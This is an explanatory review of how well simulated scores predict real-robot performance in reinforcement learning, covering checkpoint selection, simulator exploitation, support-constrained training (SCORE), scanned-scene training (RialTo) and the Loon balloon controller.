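Developers often have to choose between many checkpoints from the same training run, all with similar scores. Khor and Weng (2025) studied this choice on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*. They ran a public training program twice, with different random seeds, for up to 20,000 iterations. In one run, the average reward peaked at around iteration 3,000, dipped slightly, then recovered and fluctuated within a narrow range. The other run behaved differently in its second half, and they attributed the difference to loss of plasticity.

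The researchers tested 13 checkpoints while the robot stepped in place without disturbance. Another five checkpoints had to cross foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulated tests used MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used in training. For the disturbed test in MuJoCo, the researchers replaced the objects with forces of up to 20 newtons on the robot's feet and ankles.

The main score was the training reward without the terms for pelvis position and linear velocity, which the real robot could not measure accurately enough. A second score, the stability reward, kept only the terms for the torso's tilt and speed of rotation.

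| Real test | Predictor | Rank correlation with real score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 undisturbed | Training reward | Negative |
| 13 undisturbed | Ordinary simulated test | Below 0.25 |
| 13 undisturbed | Simulated test with a trained attacker pushing the robot | Below 0.25 |
| 13 undisturbed | Worst-case estimate, best setting | 0.55 |
| 5 disturbed, main score | Simulated test with random forces | 1.0 |
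| 5 disturbed, stability reward | Simulated test, with or without forces | −0.3 |
| 5 disturbed, stability reward | Worst-case estimate, best result | 0.9 |

These results give developers little reason to pick the checkpoint with the highest training reward, but they don't prove that simulated scores are useless. A correlation of 0.25 from 13 policies has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.35 to 0.7. The checkpoints also came from only two training runs, so they provide less independent information than 13 separately trained policies would.

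The disturbed test's correlation of −0.3 is even less conclusive, because randomly ordering five policies gives a correlation at least that far from zero about 68% of the time. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change the correlation by as much as 0.4. The perfect agreement on the main score is stronger evidence, since only one of the 120 possible orders produces it. Both scores used the same policies and physical test, so the contrast between 1.0 and −0.3 suggests that a simulator may predict one aspect of performance much better than another.

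### How the worst-case estimate works

Khor and Weng proposed ranking policies by a pessimistic version of their simulated score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the policy in simulation until its average reward is precise enough. Record q(s), the share of time that the robot spends in each state s. To keep the number of states manageable, describe each state only by the rounded values of the reward terms.
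2. Consider other ways of dividing the robot's time between the same states. Call the new shares w(s), and allow only those for which Σw(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k. The left side is zero when w equals q and increases as they move apart.
3. Find the allowed shares that give the lowest average reward. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the true minimum.
4. Rank the policies by this minimum.

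The most efficient way to lower the average is to take time away from each state in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the mean. As long as no share has to fall below zero, the result is

worst-case estimate = mean reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward.

The method therefore penalizes policies whose reward varies from moment to moment. Suppose policy A earns 1 for 90% of the time and 0 for the rest, while policy B always earns 0.85:

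| k | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.85 | B |

Penalizing unsteady behaviour is reasonable, because a robot that often comes close to losing its balance in simulation may well fall when the floor is different. But the developer has to choose k, and can't determine the right value from the simulated data.

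Khor and Weng identified k = 2.5 as the best setting by comparing the estimates with the real ranking, which a developer would not have before deployment. Trying several settings also inflates the best result. If ten unrelated predictors had no value, the highest of their correlations across 13 policies would average about 0.44. The effect here is probably smaller because estimates for different values of k are closely related. But even for a single predictor chosen in advance, a correlation of 0.55 falls just short of the usual significance threshold. A fair test would fix k first and then use new checkpoints.

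The paper also claims to prove that the worst-case estimate is always at least as likely as the ordinary average to rank two policies correctly. The first step of the proof is that the new shares reduce the variance of the reward, but policy A is a counterexample. With k = 1, its time is split 60/40 instead of 90/10, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

The next step contains a more basic mistake, which is to conclude that the estimate with the smaller upper bound on its error has the smaller error. An error of at most 5 can be larger than an error of at most 10, for example if the actual errors are 4 and 1.

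The claim is also false. If the simulator is perfect, so that A really earns 0.90 and B really earns 0.85, the ordinary average ranks them correctly, but the worst-case estimate with k = 1 reverses their order. Khor and Weng acknowledge that the worst-case shares are not necessarily closer to the real ones. The support for their method is therefore experimental and comes from 18 checkpoints.

### Recent studies with stronger correlations

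Several studies from 2026 report much better agreement. Most of them tested robot arms whose policies learned from demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

*RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network as the simulator. For eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real tests. A random order would match the leaderboard that well less than once in a thousand times. The agreement improved as the developers ran more simulated trials, which they used to test the policies on a wider variety of scenes and tasks, not to train them.

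In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated reconstruction of the real scene ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. But with only three policies, unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time.

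*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a more careful test of four checkpoints, with 5,000 simulated trials and 250 real ones. The person who ran the real trials did not know the simulated results, so they could not influence the real scores. The two sets of scores agreed closely. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong positive correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks.

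These findings are compatible with the weak correlations on the G1, because correlation depends on how different the policies are. Suppose the policies' real returns have a standard deviation of σ, and the simulator misjudges each policy by an independent error with a standard deviation of τ. The Pearson correlation is then

σ/√(σ² + τ²).

If a simulator's scores have an error of 5 points, they correlate at 0.98 with real returns when those returns vary by 25 points across policies, but at 0.37 for converged checkpoints whose real returns vary by only 2 points. The checkpoints in *Contact-Anchored Policies* came from successive versions of the training method, so they probably differed much more than neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

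Simulated scores can fail to predict real rankings even when they are widely spread. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 2,304 policies for a small four-legged robot. Each policy trained for 400,000 simulated steps, about 920 million in total, without domain randomization. They then chose ten policies with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten moved in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. Some of the reordering may be due to chance, because the robot sometimes got tangled in its cable and nobody intervened.

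Agreement between simulated and real scores also varied widely by simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for a second simulator and 0.40 for a third. Correlations for particular types of change, such as new wording or a different arrangement of objects, ranged from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning the policies on a few simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best overall. With 20, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real weaknesses less closely than without fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that the policies had adapted too closely to the simple simulated tasks.

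Testing in a second simulator can expose policies that depend on errors in the first. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies in Isaac Gym and scored them in MuJoCo on several terrains at up to ten levels of difficulty. They developed this test because high training rewards often didn't lead to stable walking on a real robot. But the 13 G1 checkpoints also came from Isaac Gym, and MuJoCo's ranking of them had a correlation of less than 0.25 with their real performance. Testing in a second simulator can therefore reveal a policy's obvious weakness without reliably ranking the remaining policies.

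### The bias in choosing the highest score

The highest of many simulated scores is partly due to luck, as with simulation optimization bias. Running more simulated test episodes reduces the effect of luck but does not correct the simulator's errors.

Suppose a developer has 100 converged checkpoints. As in the earlier example, their real returns have a standard deviation of 2, and the simulator misjudges each one by an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Returns also vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the chosen checkpoint's expected lead over the average checkpoint is:

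| How the developer chooses | Lead in simulated test | Lead in real return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average over 10 simulated episodes | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Highest average over unlimited simulated episodes | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| Best real return among the ten highest simulated averages | Not used for the final choice | 4.2 |
| Best real return among all 100 | Not used | 5.0 |

In the first row, real differences account for 4 of the 69 units of variance in the simulated scores, so only about 6% of the apparent lead is real. Unlimited simulated testing would remove the noise between episodes, but the score would still be almost 12 points too high.

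Testing the ten leading checkpoints on hardware could more than double the real gain, but the figure of 4.2 assumes exact measurements. With only ten real episodes per checkpoint and the same variation between episodes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest real average would give an expected lead of about 2.1, barely better than choosing by simulation alone.

The same calculation applies to training past convergence. If the policies are no longer improving on average, further training mainly gives the developer more checkpoints to choose from. With 1,000 checkpoints instead of 100, and unlimited simulated tests of each, the expected lead in simulation rises from 13.5 to 17.5, but the real lead rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. The actual benefit would probably be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

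This small gain also depends on a positive correlation between simulated and real returns. If the correlation is zero, choosing the highest score is no better than choosing at random. If it is negative, as it was for the training reward of the 13 G1 checkpoints, the highest-scoring checkpoint is likely to be worse than average. Longer training can also strengthen an exploit like wall-sliding, so that later checkpoints score higher in simulation but perform worse on the robot.

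## Hardware experiments that compare remedies with more simulated training

Several research teams have trained policies for the same robot in different ways and compared them on hardware. Such an experiment can separate the effect of the number of simulated samples from the effect of their content only if it varies one and holds the other fixed. Few do this completely, but some come close enough to rule out a shortage of samples as the cause of a failure.

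### The Rubik's cube hand

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). A conventional algorithm chose the moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy trained only in simulation, on roughly 13,000 years of experience.

For this project OpenAI developed automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulator with fixed parameters. The algorithm widens a parameter's range when the policy does well at the edge of that range, for example with the largest cube, and narrows it when the policy does badly there. The simulators therefore become more varied as the policy improves.

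On the real hand, the best policy succeeded in 60% of attempts at 15 face rotations and 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which need 26. These rates come from only ten attempts, and 2 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Policies that had trained for longer, over wider ranges, did better on the real hand. A policy whose ranges the engineers had set manually never got halfway through a hard scramble.

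These results can't show whether the gain came from more samples or more variety, because the method widens the ranges only when the policy improves, and improvement takes more samples. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to train one policy for just as long within narrow ranges and another briefly within the final wide ones. Variety is the more plausible cause, since extra steps at one value of friction contain no information about other values. But a policy also needs many samples to learn to cope with that variety.

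### Two arms with realistic limits

*Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Kataoka, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, 2022) came closer to separating the two. A two-armed robot had to pick up two magnetic blocks and join them within 25 seconds. In a simpler task, one arm lifted a block to a given point in the air.

The researchers trained policies for both tasks with PPO in two versions of the simulator. The realistic version limited the speed and acceleration of the joints and penalized excessive force. It also added noise to the joints' acceleration and to the measured position and angle of each block. Each policy then made 20 attempts on the real arms.

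| Task and measure | Simple simulator | Realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting: simulated steps to pass 90% success | 100 million | 190 million |
| Lifting: real success | 5% | 100% |
| Connecting: simulated steps to pass 90% success | 280 million | 1.8 billion |
| Connecting: real success | 0% | 65% |

The failures in the middle column occurred because the policy commanded sudden movements that the real joints could not follow, not because it had too few training samples. The policy had already passed 90% success in the simple simulator, so more training there could have raised its simulated success rate by less than 10 percentage points. On the real robot, it gripped the block in 75% of its attempts at the lifting task but then failed to bring it within 5 millimetres of the target.

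The number of samples still mattered in the realistic simulator, where the connecting task took more than six times as many steps to reach the same simulated success rate. A developer who added the limits but kept the old total of 280 million steps would have ended up with a half-trained policy. At four steps a second, real arms would take about 14 years to complete the 1.8 billion steps needed in the realistic simulator, but the researchers' computers took about 18 hours. That speed made it practical to train in the realistic simulator, and the added realism allowed the policy to transfer to the real arms.

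The experiment changed all the limits and noise at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. The 65% figure also counts any hardware attempt that left a gap of at most 10 millimetres between the blocks, whereas the simulation used a 1-millimetre standard. Only 35% of hardware attempts met that stricter standard, so even the better policy performed much worse on hardware than in simulation.

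### Measuring the robot and scanning the scene

System identification can provide information about the real system that extra training steps do not. Kataoka and colleagues used a simple form of it to set the noise in their simulator. They tracked real blocks with cameras, saw how much the readings varied, and added an error with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres to the simulated positions.

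Hwangbo and colleagues' comparison of motor models for the ANYmal robot is a clearer test, because only the policy trained with the model fitted to recordings from its real motors could walk.

Some tasks need an accurate copy of the scene more than accurate physics. Li, Torne and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, built a system called RialTo that trains a robot arm in a scanned copy of its workplace. A user films the room with a phone, separates the movable objects on a screen and marks the hinges and sliding joints, which took people about 15 minutes of active work. The system gives every object a mass of 0.41 kilograms and the same friction instead of measuring its physical properties. This was good enough for slow tasks such as opening drawers and shelving books.

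In one comparison, the researchers trained one policy on a scan of the drawer the robot would open and another on four other drawers from an online collection. On the real drawer, the first policy succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. If the policies were equally reliable, a difference that large in the first policy's favour would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The second policy had trained on more varied simulators, but none matched the real drawer.

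Adding the four drawers to the scanned one didn't help either. The success rate stayed at 90% on a clear table and was 80% instead of 90% among distracting objects, a difference of one attempt in ten. But four drawers are very few, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from adding thousands.

Variety in the simulated scenes did seem to help when it resembled the real conditions. Li and colleagues added distracting objects to some of the simulated scenes for a task in which the arm placed a mug on a shelf. The real arm's success rate rose from 30% to 70% in clutter and from 60% to 100% on a clear table. Each figure again comes from about ten attempts, and chance alone would produce a gain as large as the one in clutter about 9% of the time.

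### Simulator exploitation on real hardware

A policy can learn to exploit an error in an otherwise accurate scan. Li and colleagues trained a policy from scratch with PPO, rewarding only success. In simulation, it opened the door of a kitchen appliance (a toaster in one part of their paper and a microwave in another) in 62% of attempts. It pushed on the bottom of the appliance, which worked because a hinge in the scanned model was slightly out of place.

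The researchers judged the behaviour unsafe and unlikely to transfer, and they reported no hardware test of it, so the case shows exploitation in simulation but not how much performance would be lost on a robot. On the other four tasks, the same method succeeded in at most 2% of simulated attempts, while training that started from 15 real demonstrations reached 81% to 96%.

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, used a real robot to test policies that exploit flaws in the simulator. The robot was an arm with a multi-fingered hand, and its eight tasks included picking up a credit card, screwing in a light bulb and pushing a ball into a small goal. For each task, they first trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations. They then trained it further in simulation with flow policy optimization (FPO),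 a reinforcement learning method that placed no lasting limit on how far the policy could move from the demonstrations.

In the ball task, the FPO policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball under the hand, which the simulator's contact model allowed. It succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones. In the light-bulb task, the policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but on the real robot it twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp stand off the table. It succeeded in 37.5% of real attempts, compared with 50% for the original imitation policy.

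Averaged over the eight tasks, FPO raised simulated success from 1.8% to 61.8% but lowered real success from 37.8% to 17.8%. Careless tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had tried 150 combinations of settings. The original policy did 36 percentage points better in reality than in simulation, while the FPO policy did 44 points worse. The transfer drop therefore grew by 80 points, which exceeded the 60-point gain in simulation and left real success 20 points lower.

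### Restricting training to demonstrated kinds of action

Yu and colleagues illustrate their proposed remedy with a simple two-dimensional example. A robot arm has to reach a light bulb. In reality a barrier blocks the direct route, but the simulator omits it. A policy trained on real demonstrations goes around the barrier, but it moves slowly and sometimes misses the bulb.

With unrestricted training in the simulator, the policy learns the direct route, which leads to a collision in the real world. More simulated training would only make the policy take that route more consistently.

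A common safeguard penalizes the new policy for differing from the original one, much as trust-region methods limit the size of an update. This can block good changes and allow bad ones. Suppose the original policy takes a slow safe route 90% of the time, a fast safe route 10% of the time and the direct route never. If training can move at most 20 percentage points of probability, the new policy can take the fast safe route at most 30% of the time. Training could instead move those 20 points to the direct route, and would if that route scored highest in the simulator.

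Yu and colleagues restrict which actions the policy can take and leave their probabilities free. In the example, the policy could then take the fast safe route every time and the direct route never. In formal terms, training maximizes J_sim(π) subject to

supp(π) ⊆ supp(π_base),

where π_base is the original policy and the support, written supp, is the set of actions that a policy can produce for a given observation.

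Their method, called SCORE, works in four steps:

1. People demonstrate the task 90 to 170 times by controlling the real robot remotely. A flow policy then learns to imitate them. It starts from a random vector z and gradually transforms it into an action that suits the current observation o. Different values of z lead to different actions, so one policy can represent several ways of doing the task.
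2. The developers freeze this policy, which now works as a fixed function a = π_base(o, z).
3. In a scanned copy of the scene, PPO trains a small steering policy that chooses z, replacing the random draw. The main reward is for success, with light penalties for fast or jerky movement.
4. Both policies run together on the real robot, without further training.

The steering policy can only select actions that the frozen policy can produce, no matter how long the simulated training lasts. The main version of SCORE relaxes this limit by adding a small correction to the selected action, because delicate finger movements need more precision than the demonstrations provide.

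### Results on eight tasks

Yu and colleagues compared SCORE with other ways of improving a policy in simulation. All the methods started from real demonstrations and trained in scanned copies of the same scenes:

| Method | Limit on simulated training | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | No simulated training | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | None | 61.8% | 17.8% |
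| Version of RialTo | Penalty for differing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual learning | Small correction to the original action | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE, strict version | Only actions the original policy can produce | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE, main version | The same, plus a small correction | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Scores can be compared within a column but not directly between the two columns, because most of the simulated tests used a wider range of starting positions, which made them harder. FPO and the RialTo version did equally well in simulation, and both made the real robot perform worse than it did with the policy they started from. In simulation, residual learning scored only about 6 points higher than those two methods, but it clearly improved the real robot's performance.

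Each method had between 8 and 24 real attempts per task, so results for single tasks are uncertain. The average difference between SCORE and residual learning is much more certain, at 30 points with a standard error of roughly 5. This error includes variation between attempts but not variation between training runs, which can also be large.

SCORE also completed tasks in 36.8% less time than the original policy, while residual learning took 19.0% less. This fits the explanation that residual learning's small corrections can adjust a slow movement but not replace it.

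The strict version is the better test of the idea because every action comes from the frozen policy. It doubled the original success rate. Adding the small correction raised the success rate on the robot by another 11 percentage points, although it made almost no difference in simulation.

The comparison is less informative about RialTo itself, because Yu and colleagues wrote their own version for a multi-fingered hand with continuous joint control, whereas Li and colleagues had used a simple gripper and slow, coarse movements. Li and colleagues' own policies averaged 91% success with varied object positions. The penalty also needed careful tuning in the new setting. When the hand had to pinch a cube, a weak penalty led to dangerous movements and a strong one preserved the original mistakes. The best setting raised real-world success from 30% to 60%, while SCORE reached 100%.

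### Limits of the restriction

SCORE can only improve on behaviour that the original policy can produce, so how much simulated training can achieve depends on what the demonstrations contain. Yu and colleagues showed this in an experiment with the cube. They trained two imitation policies on 110 demonstrations each. In both sets, 70 demonstrations were the same kind of successful grasp. The other 40 were more successful grasps in one set, while in the other they showed a person missing, dropping or disturbing the cube and then trying again.

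Before simulated training, the two imitation policies did equally well on the robot. After it, the policy trained only on demonstrations of good grasps reached a 40% success rate, while the one whose demonstrations included recoveries from failed grasps reached 100%. Both policies had the same number of demonstrations, so the difference came from their content. The recoveries gave the second policy a way to respond to failed grasps, which simulated training could then reinforce.

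Even unsuccessful demonstrations can help. In another test, all 40 demonstrations took place on the right side of the table. Adding ten clumsy movements towards objects on the left, none of which ended in a grasp, did not improve the imitation policy, but it raised success after simulated training from 30% to 64%.

The restriction doesn't guarantee safety. It limits SCORE to actions that the trained network can produce, which may include some that no person demonstrated. It also applies to each action separately, so a series of individually reasonable actions can still lead to a situation that the demonstrations never covered. And if the simulator ranks two demonstrated actions in the wrong order, SCORE can still select the worse one, as in the two-route example.

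### Adapting to a new object

Simulated training can also adapt an existing policy when the task changes. Yu and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to grasp a bottle on a carrot, which needs a precise pinch. The policy succeeded 22% of the time. They then repeated the steering step in a simulator containing a carrot, without collecting new demonstrations, and its real-world success rate rose to 67%.

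The original bottle policy occasionally pinched the bottle by its neck, a movement that also suited the carrot. A policy that had learned to grasp a cup had no such movement, and training it in the same carrot simulator failed. In this experiment, the added simulated samples were of the new object, and they helped only when the policy had already learned a usable skill from real demonstrations.

Changes in appearance were harder to handle. When the researchers put distracting cubes near the bottle, both the original policy and its improved version failed. Further training with simulated cubes raised success to 56%, but only on one side of the table. The researchers suspected that the frozen policy couldn't tell the objects apart, a problem that choosing a different z does not solve.

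### Real data from the right places

SCORE and RialTo don't learn from further trial and error on the real robot. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested whether such experience helps and how the robot should collect it. Their robot arm had to push a puck 75 millimetres wide from the centre of a table to its edge. In simulation, they randomized the table's friction and added noise to the observations, but the policies trained this way still failed on the real arm.

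The researchers then compared two ways of continuing the training on hardware. Both used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from data collected by other policies, with identical settings:

- In direct transfer, the arm started with the policy that solved the task in simulation and collected data with its current policy as it learned.
- In exploration transfer, the arm also ran 15 policies that had trained to behave differently from one another. Together they pushed the puck in many ways, and SAC learned from the results.

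Simulated training took 20 million steps and about three hours, and fine-tuning on the robot took about 90 minutes. Direct transfer solved the task in none of its six runs, and exploration transfer solved it in all six of its own. If the choice of method made no difference and six of the twelve runs were going to succeed regardless, the probability that all six successes would be exploration transfer runs is 1 in 924.

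Both methods learned on the robot, so a lack of real data alone does not explain the result. The direct policy kept collecting data that didn't show how to push the puck properly, and it settled on a poor solution. The exploratory policies moved the puck more often, so they collected more useful data for SAC. This result is the practical counterpart of the combination-lock theorem, but six runs of one task don't establish how often the problem occurs.

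Simulation was still useful, since a policy trained from scratch on the real arm did significantly worse than either method. Direct transfer also doesn't always fail completely. When Wagenmaker and colleagues tested transfer between two simulators on a hammering task, direct transfer still learned, but more slowly than exploration transfer and with a much lower final success rate.

### Short simulated training that transferred well

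Some policies transfer well after less than 20 minutes of simulated training, including Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal policy. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a similar result for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Their walking policies trained in about 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics processor, with fast algorithms and a simple reward.

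ANYmal trained on the equivalent of 34 days of walking, and the Rubik's cube hand used about 140,000 times as much simulated experience. The hand's task was far harder, so the comparison mainly shows that no fixed number of samples makes a policy ready for the real world. Both walking projects also randomized the simulated ground and pushed the robots during training, so even a short training run can include varied conditions.

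The lifting task on Kataoka and colleagues' robot needed only about a tenth as many training steps in the realistic simulator as the connecting task, yet its policy transferred to the real robot without any failures.

Policies can even succeed more often in reality than in simulation. Across six tasks, Li and colleagues' finished policies succeeded 85.5% of the time in simulation and 90.8% in reality. The researchers had deliberately made the simulation harder than the real test, and the tasks were slow enough that errors in the simulated mass and friction did little harm. Under these conditions, further training to improve success in simulation could be expected to help the real robot too.

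### What real and simulated samples bought

Li and colleagues' work allows an unusually direct comparison, because they measured how much human time each approach took. For the task of placing a book on a shelf, they compared a policy that only imitated real demonstrations with one that also trained in the scanned scene:

| Training | Human time | Varied positions | With clutter | With disturbances |
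|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 15 real demonstrations | About 30 minutes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of 50 real demonstrations | 1 hour 45 minutes | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| RialTo with 15 real demonstrations | About 45 minutes | 90% | 70% | 60% |

Another 35 real demonstrations raised the success rate with varied positions by 30 percentage points. Simulated training raised it by 80 points and took less human time, though it needed about two days of computing per task. A person can demonstrate only a few of the ways a book might slip or a shelf might move, while the simulator can generate thousands, so in this case simulated training added variety that the extra demonstrations did not.

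Simulated demonstrations still couldn't fully replace the 15 real ones. In its last stage, RialTo trains a policy that works from depth-camera data, using a mixture of simulated and real examples. When Li and colleagues replaced the real demonstrations in this mixture with simulated ones, success with disturbances fell to less than a third on the book task and to half on a task with a plate and a rack. The swap made no difference for the drawer and the mug, where simulation and reality already agreed well.

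RialTo also weights these few real examples heavily. At the start of this stage, the 15 real demonstrations make up a quarter of the training examples, the same share as a set of 15,000 simulated ones, so each real demonstration appears about 1,000 times as often as a simulated one from that set. Policies trained with the real demonstrations also kept more distance from the book and the plate before grasping, as the human demonstrators had done, and were less likely to knock them over.

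A few more real demonstrations can raise the success rate sharply or not at all. On the book task, simulated training that started from 5 or 10 real demonstrations never succeeded, but with 15 it reached 90% success in simulation. With fewer than 15, the imitation policy never completed the task in the simulator, so reinforcement learning had no successful example to build on. Opening a drawer was easier, with 89% success from 5 demonstrations, 96% from 10, and no further gain from 15.

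The puck experiment used 20 million simulated steps but at most 43,200 real ones (90 minutes at eight steps a second), less than 1/400 as many. Those real steps were enough to solve the task, but only when exploratory policies helped collect the data.

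## What systems in use show

Laboratory tests of a policy often last only minutes or hours. Deployed systems can run for months, long enough for parts to wear and for weather or demand to change. Longer runs are also more likely to include rare events. A fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours on average has about a 1% chance of appearing in a ten-hour test and a 95% chance in 3,000 hours of use.

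Field records have their own weaknesses. Often no comparable system runs under the same conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the policy. Operators write many of the published accounts and have more reason to describe successes than failures, so a lack of reported failures is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Steering balloons with a frozen policy

Loon, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could control only their height, so they steered by moving to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. Their usual task was to stay within 50 kilometres of a chosen point on the ground. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a controller that learned this task in simulation.

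The main difficulty was that nobody knew the winds exactly. Loon's chief technology officer explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) that a balloon measures the wind only at its own position and along the path it has just flown. Everywhere else, it depends on forecasts, which according to Bellemare and colleagues are frequently wrong about the wind's direction by more than 90 degrees. A wind forecast to carry the balloon towards its target may therefore carry it away.

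The researchers put this uncertainty into the training data. *How to Drive a Balloon* describes how they modified historical weather data to create many wind scenarios, then simulated the physics of a balloon flying through them. They modified the data by adding random noise, which filled the gaps between sparse measurements with plausible winds. Osprey's commentary on the study, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, adds that the training data included the statistical uncertainty of the winds as well as the winds themselves. The policy could therefore learn to treat a doubtful forecast differently from a fresh measurement.

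This is a form of domain randomization, with variations based on real weather. The policy trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. More hours in a simulator with perfect forecasts would not have prepared it for forecast errors.

The learning algorithm was a version of DQN that estimates the range of possible returns from each action, not just the average. The policy was frozen in flight, so Loon's control system only had to run the trained network on the latest observations, minute by minute. A separate layer kept the network's commands within safe limits.

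### The flight tests

Loon first flew a learned controller over Peru in July 2019. A nearby balloon used StationSeeker, the conventional controller that engineers had refined over many years. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout the test.

A larger test over the Pacific Ocean lasted 39 days. The learned controller steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours in total, an average of about three balloons at a time. Loon chose a location where StationSeeker was known to perform very well, but the learned controller still kept balloons within range more often and used less power. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports a 7 percent improvement in time within range.

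StationSeeker headed quickly for the target, often flew past it and had to turn back. The learned controller approached more slowly and steered to stay anywhere within the target area, which saved power for when the balloon drifted out of range.

The comparison with StationSeeker makes this stronger evidence than most field records. But balloons that fly in the same region during the same weeks encounter similar weather, so 3,000 flight hours provide far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The flights also covered only 39 days, while the winds in the equatorial stratosphere reverse direction about every 14 months, according to Osprey.

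Osprey notes that weather disturbances from higher latitudes reached the tropics during the flights and probably made it easier for the balloons to stay in range. He warns that the system might not perform as well elsewhere. Bellemare and colleagues report that Loon used the controller at multiple locations around the world, but the 39-day controlled experiment took place only over the Pacific.

After the test, Loon adopted the controller for normal operations. Candido writes that this went smoothly and improved performance in almost every respect, but gives no figures or list of failures. Loon closed in 2021, so the controller was not used for the many years it would take to reveal slow changes or very rare faults.

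### Why the balloon policy transferred

One likely reason is that a balloon can recover from mistakes. If it moves to a height where the wind blows the wrong way, it can measure the wind there and move to another height a few minutes later. A walking robot that places a foot badly may have only a fraction of a second to recover. In terms of the simulation lemma, one deviation from the simulated path reduces a balloon's remaining reward only slightly.

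Another reason is that the engineers knew what the largest mismatch would be and had real data on how large it could get. A balloon in the stratosphere doesn't touch anything, so the policy also avoided the errors in contact and friction that cause trouble for walking and grasping robots. The policy could also correct its predictions during the flight. Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* (2020) quotes the researchers' explanation that the controller reacts to its environment instead of imposing a model on it.

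The flights don't show how much each of these contributed, because Loon compared the complete learned controller with a different one. To measure the effect of the added noise, Loon would have needed to fly another version of the learned controller, trained for just as long without it.

A second well-known deployment suggests that a policy can succeed without slow, forgiving conditions. A tokamak is a machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that controls all of a tokamak's magnetic coils. The coils need very frequent adjustment, whereas a balloon's controller has minutes to respond.

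In both projects the policy learned in advance and then stayed fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that such policies succeeded because the environment was stable or easy to simulate accurately, or because the deployment was too short or too limited for serious changes to appear. The Pacific test is better described as a short or limited deployment than as one in a stable environment, since the stratosphere is far from stable.

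### The argument for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed policies should never stop learning. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent has too little memory, computing power or time to find the best policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after deployment. A ride-hailing service, for example, can get this signal by observing completed trips, while a home vacuum-cleaning robot gets little feedback about how well it cleans.

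They name four sources of change after deployment. Simulated training can prepare a policy for some of these changes:

| Source of change | Example | What earlier simulated training can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Recommendations change what users like | Help, if the simulator models how users respond |
| The environment | Seasons change and hardware wears out | Help, if developers foresee the range of conditions |
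| The goals | Regulators or managers set new priorities | Help only with goals included in training |
| New situations | A rare event produces unfamiliar observations | Help only if the situation resembles something in training |

The paper's argument starts from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the real world is more complex than any agent within it can represent. Its strongest claim is that "no amount of training data" can make an agent autonomous in such a world, because every fixed policy will eventually meet situations it handles badly. An agent that keeps learning can use the reward to improve in those situations.

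The claim is convincing for changes that nobody foresaw, because data collected before such a change contain no information about it. It is less convincing for changes that developers can anticipate, because a frozen policy with memory can adapt to some of these during an episode, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that such adaptation could count as continual learning, but they leave open whether a limited memory is enough.

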